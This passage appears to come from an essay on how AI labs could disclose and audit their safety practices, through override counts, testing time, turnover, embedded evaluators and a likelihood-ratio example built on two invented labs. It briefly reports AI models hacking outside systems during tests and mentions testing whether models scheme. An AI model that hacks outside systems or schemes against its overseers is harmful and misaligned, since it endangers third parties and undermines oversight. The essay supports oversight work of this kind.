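The number of overrides is the most revealing item and the easiest to manipulate. If a lab publishes it, managers will prefer not to receive advice they might have to reject, and someone will suggest that testers call their objections "observations". The count would then fall to zero even at a lab that ignores its testers. An accurate count of zero is also ambiguous, since engineers may have fixed everything early. The lab should therefore publish the number of written warnings alongside the number of overrides, and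 show how many warnings led to a change.

The definition also has to cover more than launches. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those attacks started in tests, so a log that covered only decisions to release a model to the public might have left out the warnings.

A lab can report more testing days by counting from an early version of the model, or by calling a version final and then continuing to adjust it. An average across launches also hides the shortest testing period. If five launches had 30 days of testing and one had three, the average is more than 25 days, but the launch with three may be the one that mattered most. Publishing the figure for each model avoids this problem.

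The compute share has the same labelling problem as the staff figures, and a lab can choose a flattering week, so a full year is better than the single week in July that Anthropic's 6% is based on. Turnover is harder to disguise if the lab tracks a fixed group, such as everyone who was there in January. A simple annual rate falls when a company hires quickly. For example, 20 departures from a staff of 100 is 20%, but if hiring raises the average staff over the year to 150, the same 20 departures come to about 13%. Tracking a fixed group removes that effect, though it doesn't show who has stopped arguing but is waiting for shares to vest.

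Comparing several figures makes it harder for a lab to inflate one unnoticed. Suppose a lab doubles its safety staff from 100 to 200 by relabelling engineers. If it leaves their projects under the old label, compute per safety researcher halves. If it relabels the projects too, safety's share of compute jumps in a year when the lab announced no new safety work. A careful company could adjust all the figures at once, but that takes many people, some of whom may later leave and reveal it.

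### Who could check

Checking some of these disclosures takes no expertise in AI. An ordinary accounting firm can compare staff figures and turnover with the payroll, and it can read appointment letters to see who can dismiss the head of safety. Computer logs show when testers first had access to a version and how many chips their tests used. But an accountant can't judge whether a project was really safety research, or whether a tester's message in April was a warning that management ignored in May. Those judgments require someone who understands the work and can read internal messages.

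A few such people now exist. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's use of AI in research, would have access much like an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", both companies may argue that they have already met part of it.

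Labs limit what these evaluators can tell the public. Anthropic can't block METR's reports but can insist on narrow redactions, and its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently within a scope they agreed with the company, which can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. These terms are reasonable up to a point, since a lab shouldn't have to publish instructions for a cyberattack or its plans for next year's model.

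A useful override record contains a lot of material that a company could in good faith call confidential. For example, the company might have rejected a tester's advice because a rival was about to launch, or because it had promised a date to a big customer. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on research acceleration show how much information readers can lose when a company withholds confidential material.

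Counts would be less likely to be redacted than detailed accounts of individual cases. METR could report that it had read the files on eight releases, that safety staff had objected in writing to three of them, and that management had gone ahead with one of those three. It could also say whether the recorded reason was adequate. None of this would reveal anything about the models. An evaluator should also be free to list the questions it asked but couldn't answer, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a missing figure was zero or unavailable.

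The comparison with bank examiners is a little generous. Examiners work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason to word its findings mildly. OpenAI's other three assessors also mostly examine models rather than management. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models scheme, and Goodfire and Transluce for studying what happens inside them. They could do that work very well without ever seeing the minutes of a release meeting, unless the agreed scope includes those minutes.

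Unlike anyone who has counted safety staff before, METR works inside both companies. If it used the same definitions at each, it could settle the disagreement between the two published headcounts, one of which ranks OpenAI first and the other last. This wouldn't require unusual access or take very long.

A lab's own employees are the other check. If a lab falsely reported no overrides, the testers whose advice it had rejected would know. SB 53 protects some of those employees when they report a serious danger, and its penalty for false statements might apply to a false override count. The fine is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, but a proven lie to regulators would harm the company far more in other ways.

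### Two invented labs

Suppose two labs answer. The larger has 200 safety staff, who advise on releases but have no authority to decide them. The smaller has 30, and its head of safety has a veto and has used it to stop a model the company wanted to sell. Which lab is more likely to have real safety capacity?

Likelihood ratios are a convenient way to combine the evidence. The ratio for a fact about a lab is the estimated share of labs with real capacity for which the fact is true, divided by the estimated share of labs without real capacity for which it is true. A fact with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence. The reader starts with odds, which are the chance that the lab has real capacity divided by the chance that it doesn't, and multiplies them by the ratio for each new fact.

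All the percentages below are illustrative. Nobody has the data to estimate them.

| Fact about the lab | Share of labs with real capacity | Share of labs without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 safety staff | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| About 30 safety staff | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Two or three safety staff | 1% | 20% | 0.05 |
| No decision right | 20% | 60% | 0.33 |
| A veto that staff have used | 30% | 5% | 6 |
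| At least a month to test the final version | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Less than a week to test it | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |

Suppose that, with no other information, each lab has a 50% chance of having real capacity, which is odds of 1. The larger lab's odds become 1 × 1.5 × 0.33, or about 0.5, so its chance falls to 33%. The smaller lab's odds become 1 × 0.8 × 6, or 4.8, so its chance rises to 83%.

The difference comes almost entirely from the veto. If the two labs swapped decision rights but kept their staff, the larger would have a 90% chance of being capable and the smaller 21%. Headcount alone would make the larger lab as likely to be capable as the smaller only if a staff of 200 were more than 14 times as common among capable labs as among the others. That is hard to believe, since companies hire safety staff partly because outsiders count them.

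A pessimistic reader might start at 20% instead of 50%, which would make the chances 11% and 55%. An optimist who started at 80% would get 67% and 95%. The starting point changes how much to trust each lab but can't change their order, because it multiplies both labs' odds by the same amount.

The ratio of 6 is more doubtful, because a company that knew outsiders were looking for used vetoes could let its head of safety veto a minor product that was going to fail anyway. If 15% of the labs without real capacity could show a veto of that kind, instead of 5%, the ratio would drop to 2 and the smaller lab's chance to 62%. What the veto stopped and what the company gave up therefore matter a great deal, and an evaluator who had seen the file could report both without naming the model.

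Testing time can reverse the order. Suppose the larger lab gives its testers at least a month with the final version, while the smaller lab gives them less than a week. The chances become 56% for the larger lab and 49% for the smaller, which makes them nearly equal. The smaller lab's head of safety can veto anything, but the testers may not find the problem in time. Someone who knew only about the veto would have been far too confident in the smaller lab.

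Good records could also raise the estimate for the larger lab, even if its formal rules stay the same. Suppose they show that management gave up an expensive launch because staff advised against it, and assume that this happens at 50% of capable labs and 10% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is then 5, which raises the probability that the lab is capable from 33% to 71%. OpenAI's decision to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra is a real example of roughly this kind, although the political pressure on the company that month would justify a lower ratio.

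It is easy to overstate the evidence by counting one event several times. A delayed launch, the newspaper story about it and an interview about it with the head of safety are a single piece of evidence. If that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5, counting it once raises a probability from 50% to 83%. Counting it three times multiplies the odds by 125 and raises the probability to above 99%.

A refusal to answer is also evidence, but how much depends on what other labs do. While most labs keep their testing times private, 60% of capable labs and 75% of the rest might stay silent, and silence would lower the smaller lab's chance of being capable only from 83% to 79%. If nearly all labs published the figure, so that only 10% of capable labs and 60% of the others stayed silent, silence would lower that chance to 44%. This is a good reason to ask every lab the questions at once, even if the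 first answers are disappointing.

Headcount matters most when the team is very small. In the table, going from three people to 30 multiplies the odds by 16, while going from 30 to 200 less than doubles them. Simply multiplying the ratios would give a lab with three safety staff and a veto they had used a 23% chance, which is too high. Three people can test so little that they will rarely find the problems the veto is meant to stop, so its ratio should be much lower than 6. With a ratio of 1.5, the chance is 7%. A lab in that position should hire testers before it changes its organization chart.
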